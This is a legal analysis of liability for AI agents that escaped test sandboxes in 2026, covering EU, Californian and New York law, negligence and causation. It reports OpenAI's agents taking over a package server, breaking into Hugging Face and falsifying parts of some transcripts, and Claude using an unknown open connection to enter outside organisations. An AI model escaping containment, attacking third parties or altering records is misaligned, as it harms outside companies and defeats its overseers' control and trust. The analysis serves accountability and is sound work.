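The Commission might also argue that OpenAI's unreleased research model and one of its products are one model with one set of duties, if both came from the same large pre-training run (the first and biggest stage of training). Under the Commission's guidelines, as BDO's *Navigating the AI Act* summarises them, a model's lifecycle begins with that run and includes the development that follows. The code requires providers to manage risk throughout the lifecycle, including before release. The Commission would need OpenAI's records to show that the two models came from the same run.

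A third argument treats use inside the company as a form of release. In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, Pistillo (2025) argues that a developer puts an AI system into service when it makes the system available for its own staff's work, even if it never sells it. The Commission's 2024 explanation gives this some support, because its exception for models used only in internal processes does not cover those with systemic risk. But the argument applies better to a model that writes a company's software than to one being tested, and Pistillo accepts that development and testing before any deployment are probably excluded. The Act also refers to a provider's own use *in the Union*, which weakens the argument if the work takes place in California.

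Pistillo also looks at EU chemicals law, which exempts small-scale scientific research "under controlled conditions", with measures in place to limit people's exposure. By analogy, a developer that loses control of a test would have a weaker claim to the exclusion for scientific research. This argument is more convincing than the official's point about market effects, but it would be of limited help to the Commission because the companies can rely on the separate exclusion for testing, which contains no such condition.

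The testing exclusion has one exception, for testing "in real world conditions", which the Act defines as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. The UK AI Security Institute's July test, which deliberately allowed internet access, is closer to this than ExploitGym, which OpenAI intended as a simulation. The exclusion could therefore protect a company more when its system reaches the real world by mistake than when the company planned it.

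The Commission's case is therefore fairly strong for models already on the market but doubtful for a model that was never released. The Commission acknowledges in its guidelines that only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

### The Commission's inquiries

The Commission gained powers to investigate and fine on August 2, 2026, a few weeks after the Hugging Face attack. The underlying duties had applied for a year by then, as Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* points out. OpenAI and Anthropic may argue that the Commission cannot fine them for what happened before August 2. That argument would not cover the September 20 breach, when another OpenAI model reached the live internet during training.

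The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 29. Some concerned the safety and security of advanced models, but the Commission didn't name the recipients. On October 14, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic over the agents' attacks. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, confirmed that the AI Office had sent requests about security, outside evaluation and monitoring. The Office had found that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report.

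KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that the European Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic two requests each and received their replies on November 24. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, whether any had affected European companies, and how the developers had changed their risk assessments since.

Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies as early as that month, though the decision could slip to January. Its unnamed sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This theory does not require showing that an escape puts a model on the market, but it would still fail if the exclusion for testing applies. As of December 6, the Commission had not opened proceedings and was still assessing the replies, according to Stanciuc (2026),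 in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

The form of the Commission's requests could also matter. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* notes that the Commission can make a simple request for information or demand it by formal decision, and that it has not disclosed which it used here. Mondaq reports that a provider that ignores a request or gives a misleading answer can face the same maximum fine as for breaking the main rules. The companies could therefore be at legal risk over their answers even if a court later decides that the research exclusion protected the tests.

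### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, expressly covers a developer's internal use of its own models, and Pistillo contrasts it with the EU's AI Act for that reason. SB 53 applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, whether or not they release it. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

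A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it manages catastrophic risk. It must cover internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around the people or systems overseeing it. The developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of risk from internal use, normally every three months.

Developers must then follow the frameworks they publish, so a safety promise that a company made voluntarily can become enforceable in California. If ExploitGym counted as large-scale internal use, for example, California's attorney general could ask whether OpenAI had the safeguards against misalignment that its framework required.

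However, the law treats a single incident as a catastrophe only if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also be of a listed type, such as a cyberattack that an AI carries out without meaningful human oversight or a model evading its developer's control. The Hugging Face attack was of a listed type, but on the known facts it was far below the required scale.

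Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Three of the four kinds of reportable incident require actual harm: catastrophic harm, death or injury following unauthorised access to a model's weights, and death or injury following a loss of control of a model. The fourth covers a model that, outside an evaluation designed to bring out such behaviour, deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

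Only the fourth kind could fit the 2026 incidents. OpenAI's agents falsified small parts of some transcripts during a test of hacking, not deception, but OpenAI could argue that the changes never affected the logs its monitors use. Anthropic's agents mostly used a connection left open by mistake and had no need to deceive Anthropic. A developer's agents can therefore break into several outside companies without SB 53 requiring the developer to report it.

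Under SB 53, California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. For a leading developer, that is much less than the EU AI Act's maximum fine for providers of general-purpose models, which is 3% of worldwide annual turnover. SB 53 does not give people outside the company a right to sue for compensation if they are injured.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, but it does not take effect until January 1, 2027, too late for any of the 2026 incidents. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 would have covered containment failures more directly. Its reportable incidents included a critical failure of technical controls and a model acting on its own without a user's request, if either event showed an increased risk of critical harm. Before the governor signed, lawmakers agreed to replace much of the text with language modelled on California's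 law. New York kept a shorter general reporting deadline than California's, at 72 hours, and higher penalties, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

### Federal pre-emption and the attorneys general

Federal law can override, or *pre-empt*, state law. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and asked for proposals for a federal law to replace many of them. An executive order cannot itself repeal a state statute. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* describes the Take It Down Act, which deals with intimate images, as the main AI-specific law that Congress has enacted. No general federal statute appears to displace SB 53 or RAISE, although Congress could still pass one or a court could block either law.

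State attorneys general can investigate without an AI statute. More than a dozen have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the Hugging Face incident, according to Axios, which sees the requests as a sign of possible scrutiny under consumer-protection, privacy or computer-crime laws. The requests don't accuse OpenAI of breaking any law, but they make it much harder for the company to explain later deletions as routine. Preservation is important because the case depends on computer records, and OpenAI had already wiped the agents' first message board when it rebuilt the package server in early July.

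Privacy law could apply because it protects personal data whether the AI that intrudes is a product or an experiment. Claude, for instance, got into a live database during Anthropic's tests. If a breach of personal data puts people at risk, EU law generally gives the organisation responsible for the data 72 hours from learning of the breach to tell a regulator. Neither of the two victims that Anthropic reached before publishing had noticed the intrusion, so they could meet such a duty only if Anthropic told them. Foley Hoag's *When AI Becomes The Hacker* (2026) points out that it is unclear whether the developer must itself notify anyone.

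### Why computer-crime law fits badly

Hugging Face reported the July break-in to law enforcement before anyone knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible. A person who deliberately did the same things would almost certainly have committed crimes. Most hacking offences under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American statute, require someone to access a computer intentionally without authorisation. Foley Hoag observes that nobody at OpenAI intended to hack Hugging Face. Prosecutors cannot charge an AI model, even though many of the agents recognised that Hugging Face was off limits.

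The statute mentions recklessness, but in relation to the damage that follows a break-in. A person who intentionally breaks in and recklessly causes damage faces heavier punishment than one who breaks in and causes none. Recklessly poor containment does not amount to an intentional break-in. The statute also allows some victims to sue for their losses, but they too must prove a violation, so Hugging Face would face the same obstacle in a civil case.

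British law has a similar gap. Under the Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person commits the basic hacking offence only if they know the access is unauthorised. The more serious offence of impairing a computer covers recklessness about the impairment, but the person must still know that the act itself is unauthorised.

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, doubts that a criminal case over the Hugging Face attack would succeed. In UW Tech Policy Lab's *Legal gray area surrounds AI models launching cyberattacks, Co-Director says* (2026), he says the company or person would have to be at least reckless, which he describes as being "substantially certain the crime would occur" and going ahead anyway. This is stricter than the more common definition in American criminal law, which is consciously ignoring a substantial and unjustifiable risk, even if the harm is far from certain.

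A second failure is more likely than a first to meet either test, because the company knows what happened before. OpenAI's July 7 restart is an early example, since responders had found on July 5 that agents had administrator control of the package server. But before restarting, the company repaired the flaw it knew about, and it says the leaders in charge did not know about the agents' message board. To prove recklessness, a prosecutor would have to show that someone was actually aware of the danger to outsiders.

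Prosecutors could try to add together what different employees knew. A federal appeals court allowed this in a 1987 case against the Bank of New England, but other courts have been reluctant to follow it. At OpenAI, the combined knowledge would include the forbidden internet access that one team noticed in May and the server takeover that responders found on July 5. That might establish that the company was aware of a substantial risk, but hardly that it was nearly certain the agents would attack another company.

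The disclosures of July 2026 made it harder for companies to plead ignorance. Now that such attacks have started, Calo expects it to be fairly easy to show that a company should have foreseen the next one, UW Tech Policy Lab reports. Suppose a company's agents break into an outside business through a shared server. An engineer warns the managers that the opening is still there, but they restart the same agents on the same impossible tasks to meet a deadline. If the agents then attack someone else, the managers have consciously ignored a substantial risk. The breach at OpenAI on September 20 also followed a known failure, but it was quite different because the company had strengthened its safeguards beforehand, caught the breach within minutes and then halted the work.

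The number of runs complicates Calo's test. If each run has a 1% chance of an escape and the company launches 1,000 independent runs, the chance of at least one escape is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99.99%. The company could then be almost certain that some agent will escape, even though each one will probably stay contained. Courts would probably hesitate to treat this as criminal knowledge. A firm that builds skyscrapers can be nearly sure that a worker will eventually be hurt, but people don't conclude from this that it meant to hurt anyone. The case for criminal knowledge would be much stronger with evidence that the company expected a particular kind of attack on outsiders.

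Even managers who clearly ignored the danger might escape conviction for hacking, because recklessness about containment isn't intentional access. To punish this reliably, legislators would probably have to create a new offence of recklessly running an AI system that breaks into other people's computers.

### Which laws reach a failure during testing

| Law | Failure in the developer's own tests | Failure after release |
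|---|---|---|
| AI Act: systemic-risk duties | Disputed, with the strongest case for models already on the market | Covered |
| AI Act: labelling of chatbots and deepfakes | Not covered | Covered, but unrelated to containment |
| SB 53: published safety framework | Covered if the test counts as internal use and the framework applies to it | Covered |
| SB 53: incident reports | Covered only if there is serious harm or qualifying deception of the developer | Same limits |
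| RAISE Act | Similar to SB 53, from January 1, 2027 | Similar to SB 53, from January 1, 2027 |
| Data-breach laws | Covered if personal data is involved, though the developer's own duty is unclear | Same |
| Computer-crime laws | Covered in principle, but usually only with intent | Same |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Probably not covered if the developer never supplied the model | Covered for defective products supplied from December 9, 2026 |

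## Negligence: when is containment unreasonably weak?

Most statutes that apply to a containment failure don't compensate victims, so people harmed by an agent will usually have to sue for negligence. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* describes negligence as the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing American law. Courts have very little experience with escaped AI agents, so lawyers will argue largely from older cases involving, for example, escaped viruses and drifting barges.

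### Does a developer owe a duty to strangers?

AI developers almost certainly owe a duty of care when the harm is physical. A company owes reasonable care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk of injury or property damage, and *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) concludes that this duty already applies to AI developers.

A developer can owe the public a duty of care even if it hasn't sold or released anything. In 2001, anthrax sent by mail killed Robert Stevens, a photo editor in Florida. His widow sued the US government, alleging that the anthrax had come from a poorly secured army laboratory. Florida's Supreme Court held in 2008 that a laboratory working with such material owes the public a duty to guard against its theft and misuse. Ramakrishnan uses the case to argue that a developer must protect its model's weights from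 thieves. If so, the developer would seem to have the same duty to guard against its own agent getting out.

Purely financial loss is much harder to recover. The best-known English example is *Weller v Foot and Mouth Disease Research Institute* (1965). The institute kept foot-and-mouth virus for research. Cattle nearby caught the disease, and the authorities closed the local cattle markets. Weller, a firm of auctioneers, sued the institute for the income it would have earned from sales there. The judge ruled against the firm even though he assumed that the virus had escaped through the institute's carelessness and that the firm's loss was foreseeable. The institute owed a duty to the cattle's owners because the virus could damage their property, but it owed none to the auctioneers, who had no property at risk.

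California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, takes a similar view. A leak at the Aliso Canyon gas storage site, which began in 2015, forced thousands of households near Los Angeles from their homes, and local businesses lost customers for months. In 2019 the state's Supreme Court refused to let the businesses sue in negligence for lost income alone. Courts worry that such claims have no clear limit, because if the auctioneers could sue, the hauliers and the café beside the market could too.

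In the earlier example of an agent that deletes part of a parcel company's delivery schedule, the shops whose goods arrive late are like the auctioneers. The parcel company is closer to the cattle owners, although courts disagree about whether deleted data counts as damaged property.

The companies that agents broke into in 2026 could also have trouble recovering their losses. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that repeatedly gets into a company's online database. It destroys nothing, but the company spends a lot of money to understand the threat and protect itself. Ramakrishnan concludes that tort law currently offers this company no remedy, citing *Intel v Hamidi* (2003), in which a former employee sent mass emails to Intel's staff. California's Supreme Court rejected Intel's claim because the emails had neither damaged nor slowed its computers. Some of the companies that Claude entered may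 be in a similar position. Hugging Face has a better argument, because OpenAI's agents ran their own programs on its servers and altered a private code repository.

The rule about financial loss has exceptions. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, notes that many courts have relaxed it for data breaches, and that some allow claims for financial loss if they can limit them to an identifiable group. In 1985, for example, New Jersey's Supreme Court let an airline sue a railway after a chemical leak forced the airline to evacuate its terminal, because the railway should have known that this particular neighbour was at risk. In England, UK Human Rights Blog's *Leaky sandboxes and bursting reservoirs* (2026) suggests that victims might use trespass to goods, a tort that protects possessions from interference, but finds no case about someone getting into a database unintentionally.

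Ramakrishnan wants courts to go further and recognise a new duty on developers to take care not to create and release agents that do things that would be crimes or intentional torts, such as fraud, if a person did them. For the database example, a court would draw on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. One argument for the duty is that many developers have promised governments to guard against this kind of behaviour. Another is that the developer made the agent, including its tendency to misbehave. A 2023 case provides some precedent. New York's highest court let investors sue a bank for carelessly supervising an employee who had defrauded them, though their loss was purely financial.

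This would extend the law, and to help Hugging Face it would have to cover agents that escape as well as those a developer releases. But the extension would be fairly narrow. The company the agent broke into could sue, but most people who lost money because that company's service was down could not.

### The Hand formula

If there is a duty, the claimant next has to show that the developer breached it. American lawyers often start from *United States v Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge had broken loose in New York harbour, hit a tanker and sunk while the man in charge of it was ashore. Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the owner should have kept someone on board. He reasoned that leaving out a precaution is careless if

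B < P × L

B is the burden of the precaution, L is the size of the loss, and P is the probability of that loss. Since few precautions remove a risk completely, P is best read as the amount by which the precaution lowers that probability.

Suppose a developer's sandboxes all get their software from one shared server that can reach the internet. For $2 million, the developer could give each sandbox its own copy of the software and remove the server. An escape would cause $500 million in damage. Nothing has gone wrong so far, and the developer reasonably estimates that the change would lower the chance of an escape by 0.1 percentage points. The expected saving is 0.001 × $500 million, or $0.5 million. This is less than the $2 million cost of the change, so the developer can reasonably leave the server in place.

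A month later, staff find that agents have been using the server to get onto the internet. A reasonable estimate of the reduction in risk is now 5 percentage points, which makes the expected saving 0.05 × $500 million, or $25 million. The developer would be careless not to spend the $2 million.

The price and the possible damage are the same as before, and only the developer's information has changed. This is why so much of a negligence case is about notice. The answer changes at 0.4 percentage points, because $2 million is 0.4% of $500 million. The claimant therefore has to prove only that the warnings should have raised the developer's estimate above this fairly low threshold, not that an escape was likely.

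Negligence law uses the estimate a reasonable company would have made from what it knew or should have known. In negligence cases, courts generally treat what employees learn in the course of their work as the company's knowledge. Two OpenAI teams had seen the agents' message board, so OpenAI's point that the leaders handling the July 5 compromise didn't know about the board would help the company much less here than in a criminal case.

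The claimant also chooses which missing precaution to complain about, and will look for the least burdensome one that would have worked. Hugging Face could argue that OpenAI should have applied the monitoring software it already had, or waited a few more days before restarting the tests. It wouldn't need to argue that OpenAI should have rebuilt its research network. OpenAI could reply that the burden includes delay to work that benefits the public, since tests of hacking ability help defenders prepare. Courts do consider an activity's social value, but the safer test Hugging Face would be asking for would still have produced most of that benefit.

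The formula's main weakness is that nobody knows P precisely, and the court estimates it after the accident. In 1995 Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked people whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. About a quarter of those judging in advance said it should. Others were told that the flood had happened and asked whether the city had been careless not to take the precaution. More than half said yes, even though the judge had told them not to let hindsight affect their answer. An AI developer may therefore well lose even with a good argument that an escape looked unlikely at the time.

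### Custom and published standards

OpenAI and Anthropic could point out that they weren't the only ones with weak test environments. *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), another of Hand's cases, shows why this wouldn't be enough. Two tugs lost their barges in a storm off the Atlantic coast in 1928. The tugs had no working radio receivers, so their crews missed the forecasts that sent other vessels to shelter. Most tug owners didn't supply radios at the time, but Hand still found the tugs unseaworthy, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device. As Kierans and colleagues explain, the reasoning compared the cost of a radio with the value of the lost cargo. (This was the Hand formula, fifteen years before Hand wrote it down.)

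Choi argues that a reasonable AI developer would have to know the techniques in common use but wouldn't have to adopt cutting-edge research. Blocking outgoing network traffic by default is old and common. Using one AI model to read another's reasoning for signs of misbehaviour is much newer, so another developer might have an excuse for not having it in June 2026. OpenAI had such a monitor, which makes it harder to explain why these tests ran without it.

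Choi also discusses a more lenient test that courts use for doctors and lawyers, who are liable only if they depart from the customary practice of their profession. Where a profession has several schools of thought, following any accepted one is enough to avoid liability. Choi says this test is arguably a better fit for AI, because methods change quickly and experts disagree about which are reasonable.

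This test would be too generous for containment, because there are so few leading developers that the likely defendants would largely be setting their own standard. Experts also largely agree on the basics. For example, no school of thought holds that a hacking agent should have an internet connection its operator doesn't know about.

Claimants can use published standards to show what other people thought reasonable before the accident. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that courts generally treat a failure to follow safety standards or best practices as strong evidence of negligence. Following them helps the defendant but doesn't guarantee a win. Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary AI standards therefore already have legal force, whatever their drafters intended. The minimum standards due in January 2027 under the voluntary White House accord could matter in court for this reason.

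A vague standard has little value as evidence. Choi points out that NIST's AI Risk Management Framework leaves measures and thresholds to "human judgment", so a claimant would struggle to prove that anyone had broken it. NIST's ordinary computer-security controls would be more useful, since an engineer can answer yes or no when a lawyer asks whether the network blocked traffic by default.

### Broken statutes and broken promises

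Breaking a statute can be even stronger evidence, and in many American states it can settle the question of breach. Lawyers call this *negligence per se*. It applies only if the statute was meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. In the classic illustration, the 1874 English case *Gorris v Scott*, a shipowner ignored an order to keep sheep in pens, and a storm washed the sheep overboard. Pens would have saved them, but the owner of the sheep couldn't rely on the order, because it was meant to stop disease from spreading between animals.

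A claimant relying on California's SB 53 could have the same difficulty. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks, but its purpose is to prevent catastrophes. If an agent breaks into one company's servers and does $3 million of damage, the developer can argue that the statute was meant to prevent a different kind of harm. The claimant could reply that the statute is meant to prevent agents from evading their developers' control, and that only the amount of damage differs. A court might accept either argument. Even if it rejected negligence per se, it could still treat the developer's failure to follow its framework as ordinary evidence of carelessness.

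A company's internal rules are evidence too, but they don't set the legal standard. In *Wal-Mart v Wright* (2002), a customer who had slipped on a puddle relied on the store's safety manual. Indiana's Supreme Court held that a company may ask more of its staff than the law does, and that breaking its own rule doesn't prove it was careless. If it did, companies would have a reason to write less demanding manuals.

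OpenAI now expects staff to pause a run if they can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. If staff miss that deadline and an agent hurts someone in the meantime, a jury will probably hear about the rule. OpenAI could argue that 30 minutes was an ambitious target and that a reasonable company might have taken two hours.

### Can a claimant use later repairs as evidence?

After the July attack, OpenAI moved its research sandboxes to virtual machines, removed the shared package server from them and extended its monitoring. American courts mostly don't let claimants use such changes to prove negligence. Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence bars this use of measures taken after an injury, and California has a similar rule. These rules are meant to avoid discouraging companies from making repairs. English judges have no fixed rule but are wary of the same inference, which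 Baron Bramwell mocked in 1869 as the idea that "because the world gets wiser as it gets older, therefore it was foolish before".

Rule 407 has important limits:

- A claimant can use later repairs for other purposes. If OpenAI claimed that it couldn't practicably have run its tests without a shared package server, Hugging Face could show that OpenAI has since removed it.
- The rule covers only measures taken *after* the injury in question. OpenAI rebuilt the package server on July 6, before agents broke into Hugging Face, so Hugging Face could use the rebuild to show what OpenAI already knew. By the same logic, anyone injured by an OpenAI agent today could point to all the changes made in August.
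- Several American courts have held that the rule excludes the repair but not the investigation that led to it. A claimant could therefore try to use the reports both companies published, including the August post in which OpenAI wrote that early signals should have led to an earlier response.

### Must the developer foresee the exact flaw?

OpenAI (2026) emphasises that its agents got out through a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, the commercial software that ran its package server. If nobody knew about the flaw, it may seem unfair to blame OpenAI for not fixing it.

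In general, though, only the kind of harm has to be foreseeable. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), post office workers in Edinburgh left an open manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. A boy of eight knocked a lamp into the hole, its vapour exploded, and he was badly burned. The explosion was a freak event, but the House of Lords allowed his claim because anyone could foresee that a child might burn himself on a lamp. Choi applies the same principle to AI. It is enough that a developer could foresee the general nature of the harm, even if the model's behaviour was too unpredictable for the developer to foresee the specific harm.

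*Roe v Minister of Health* (1954) is probably the most helpful precedent for OpenAI. A hospital stored glass ampoules of anaesthetic in disinfectant. Disinfectant seeped in through cracks too fine to see, and injections from the ampoules paralysed two patients. When this happened in 1947, nobody knew that glass could crack in this way. The Court of Appeal held that the hospital had not been negligent, and Lord Denning warned against looking at a 1947 accident "with 1954 spectacles". He added that making the same mistake in 1954 would be negligent, because the profession knew about the danger by then.

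The two cases are consistent. In *Hughes* the workers had good reason to guard the manhole, regardless of exactly how an accident might happen, whereas in *Roe* the hospital had no reason to think its method was dangerous. The issue for OpenAI is therefore whether it had reason to guard against agents taking over the package server, even if it couldn't have known how they would do it.

OpenAI can say that its sandbox had no direct internet connection and that it repaired the package server and tightened access after the July 5 compromise. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the flaw that agents used after the rebuild as separate and also previously unknown. No AI agent was known to have broken into an outside company this way before, and Hugging Face's chief executive called the attack "possibly the first of its kind" (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused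 by one of its models*, 2026). UK Human Rights Blog suggests that OpenAI may not have been negligent if the flaw wasn't reasonably evident to it.

Hugging Face would answer that the agents were taking a test of finding and exploiting software flaws, with their safety filters switched off. The most obvious risk was that they might find a flaw in the software they could reach. By July 7, agents had already used the server to reach the internet and had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI then gave the same kind of agents a repaired version of the same server. Lawyers and researchers had been describing this kind of accident for years. In 2024, for example, van der Merwe and colleagues described a hypothetical model that writes a computer worm during a test. The worm gets out through a flaw in the developer's containment, and the developer may be liable for the damage.

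OpenAI may have had a further warning. Axios reports that on July 20 OpenAI disclosed a separate incident in which a different model had escaped its sandbox and posted to GitHub, the code-sharing website. If that escape happened before July 7, OpenAI would find it even harder to argue that the later attack was unforeseeable.

Hugging Face has the stronger argument about anything that happened after the restart. If the agents had attacked the company in May, before anyone at OpenAI had seen them use the server to communicate or get online, the case would have been much more like *Roe*.

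Anthropic, by contrast, had fewer warnings but a much simpler gap in its containment. Claude used an internet connection that neither Anthropic nor its testing partner, Irregular, knew was open. Anthropic can argue that it hired a specialist company to build the test environment and reasonably relied on that company. The first break-ins happened in April, before any of the summer's disclosures, and Anthropic knew of no earlier case in which Claude had attacked a real organisation during a test.

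A claimant could reply that the danger was foreseeable without any earlier incident. Anthropic was telling a capable model to break into computers. Everyone involved understood that this was acceptable only because the computers were fictional and the environment was offline, so the first thing to rule out was an open connection. Irregular may share the blame, but that wouldn't excuse Anthropic from checking.

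The Hand formula strongly supports this reply. Suppose the check takes an engineer an afternoon and costs $1,000, and a break-in would cost an outside company $1 million. The check is worth making if it lowers the risk of a break-in by more than 0.1 percentage points. Lack of notice helps a defendant less when the precaution is inexpensive, so it helps very little when the precaution is to try loading a web page from inside the sandbox. Anthropic's best arguments are probably that its reliance on Irregular was reasonable and that the victims' losses were purely financial.

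Developers will find it harder to use any of these defences from now on because the publicity has put the whole industry on notice, much as every hospital was expected to know about cracked ampoules by 1954.

### Ramakrishnan's case for negligence

Many legal scholars would prefer to hold AI developers liable without proof of carelessness. Ramakrishnan instead defends negligence as the main basis for AI liability, partly because it covers more cases than product liability law, which applies only to products that a company sells or distributes. Product liability wouldn't cover a model that escapes during internal use or one stolen from storage. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was never meant for release, so negligence has a clear practical advantage in that case.

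Another argument for negligence is that AI developers capture only part of the value their models create. If they had to pay for all the harm, including harm they couldn't reasonably have prevented, they might withhold useful abilities, such as answering medical questions. Under negligence, a court can consider the benefits when deciding what was reasonable. This argument is stronger for released models than for containment, because the public gains very little from a flawed sandbox.

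Ramakrishnan also argues that negligence gives better incentives when a disaster could bankrupt the developer. In one example, a developer with $5 billion in assets risks causing $200 billion of harm and can choose among three levels of safety. The last two columns below show the cost of each level plus the expected harm, first counting all the harm and then only what the developer could pay.

| Safety level | Cost | Remaining risk | Cost plus all expected harm | Cost plus expected payout if always liable |
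|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4,000 million | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2,010 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1,050 million | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million |

Society would do best with the comprehensive level, but a selfish developer that is always liable would choose the basic level, where its own total cost is lowest. Suppose instead that it is liable only if careless, and that courts accept the advanced level as reasonable care. It would then choose the advanced level, because it would spend $50 million and owe nothing, which is less than its $60 million total at the basic level.

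On these figures, negligence gives the developer too weak an incentive to adopt the comprehensive level, although Ramakrishnan suggests that the incentive would be significant under negligence too. Even with no safety measures, the developer's expected payout is only 2% of $5 billion, or $100 million, so liability for damages alone can't make a $200 million precaution worthwhile for the developer. Ramakrishnan concedes that, in general, liability can't produce enough care against harm too large for the developer to pay for.

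Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours stricter liability, objects that negligence is useless when no reasonable precaution could have prevented the harm. If current science can't predict what a model will do, a court can't name anything the developer should have done differently. Ramakrishnan replies that running or releasing the model can itself be negligent. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a cricket ball flew out of a ground and hit a woman in the road. Balls had left the ground so rarely that the House of Lords found no negligence, but Lord Reid added that if a club can't play somewhere without substantial risk to others, it shouldn't play there. Similarly, a developer that can't build a strong enough sandbox for a dangerous test should postpone the test. Ramakrishnan found no lawsuit in which an AI developer argued in its defence that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to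 predict or prevent. The developers all argued that they had taken reasonable precautions.

Negligence depends partly on whether a developer knew about a danger, which can discourage developers from looking for one, and Ramakrishnan takes this problem seriously. A developer that studies how its agents misbehave collects evidence of its own knowledge, which can also expose it to punitive damages (extra damages meant as punishment). Anthropic found its incidents by searching its own records, but a more cynical developer might have chosen not to look. That choice is risky because a court can also consider what a company *should* have known, but a claimant may never find the evidence if the developer didn't collect it. Ramakrishnan therefore doesn't want society to rely on lawsuits alone and calls for regulators or independent experts to make sure that developers investigate.

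### Can courts judge frontier engineering?

Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin, writing mainly about self-driving cars, argue that negligence cases over AI would become expensive disputes about obscure engineering failures. Judges and juries would have to decide whether a system few people understand should have been built differently. Ramakrishnan answers that courts already decide whether a car company was careless by looking at its policies, accident rates and decisions about what to sell. They don't need to understand every calculation inside an AI model, just as they don't need neuroscience to decide whether a driver was careless.

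This answer works well for the containment failures of 2026. A jury doesn't have to know why the model behaved as it did to understand that staff saw agents using a forbidden connection, that a responder advised against stopping the run, and that nobody checked whether a supposedly offline test was offline.

Negligence works less well when a developer has taken the standard precautions and a model still escapes. The court would have to decide whether three layers of isolation were enough or a fourth was necessary, and how much testing the sandbox needed for a model more capable than any before it. Choi points out that decades of effort have failed to establish what counts as "reasonable" software development, and that there is little evidence that any one approach is clearly safer. Expert witnesses may not settle this, since many of the people who know enough have worked for the leading developers,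 and Ramakrishnan suspects that some still own shares in them.

The September 20 breach at OpenAI would have been a case of this kind if the model had hurt anyone. OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards before the breach and caught it quickly, but a claimant could still argue that the company should have found the misconfigured part of its network earlier. Without an agreed test for sandboxes, a jury would have little to judge that argument by except the opinions of each side's paid experts.

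## Who answers for what the AI did itself

A developer whose agent breaks into another company without being told to can still face a negligence claim, because the claim is about the developer's weak containment, regardless of who or what chose the target. After the attack on Hugging Face, the security trainer Rob T. Lee asked whether "we didn't tell the AI to do that" ends the liability question, according to eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* Aaron Rieke, a former Federal Trade Commission official, said at a panel covered by Keith (2026), in *Panel*, that lawyers will pursue the company rather than the model.

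*How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) finds that wherever the law has addressed the question, it classes AI systems as objects. An object can't owe anyone a duty or pay damages, so courts look for a person or company to hold liable instead. If they find none, they treat the harm as an accident, so a developer that blames its model is in effect arguing that nobody is responsible.

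The agent's choices still matter to causation, which the claimant has to prove. Hugging Face's chief executive has said that the company won't sue for now, so the argument over OpenAI's part may never reach a judge, but another victim may sue.

### Would better containment have prevented the harm?

*Factual causation* depends on whether the harm would have happened anyway. In *Barnett v Chelsea and Kensington Hospital* (1969), three night watchmen felt ill after drinking tea, and a hospital doctor sent them away without seeing them. One of them died of arsenic poisoning. The doctor had been careless, but the man's widow lost her case because treatment would have come too late to save him.

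In a containment case, the court works out what would have happened if the developer had taken the precaution the claimant says it neglected. This is easy in the Anthropic case, because a quick check would have revealed the open connection, and closing it would have left Claude no way to reach the three organisations.

Hugging Face's case against OpenAI depends on which precaution it says OpenAI should have taken. If it argued that OpenAI should have repaired the package server after July 5, it would lose on causation, because OpenAI did repair the server and the agents got out through another flaw. It would do better to argue that OpenAI should have removed the server. OpenAI could reply that such determined agents would have found another way out, but when an agent tried one on July 9, through the virtual machine around its sandbox, the network controls stopped it.

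Switching the safety filters back on would almost certainly have prevented the attack. Voss (2026), in *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*, points to an experiment in the ExploitGym paper, which OpenAI researchers helped write. With the normal filters on, an earlier model, GPT-5.5, used no tools in 88.2% of runs, and the filters blocked every attempt to exploit a flaw. But the precaution has to be one that a reasonable company would have taken, as well as effective. OpenAI had turned the filters off to measure what its models could do without them, so Hugging Face would struggle to show that this was careless in itself.

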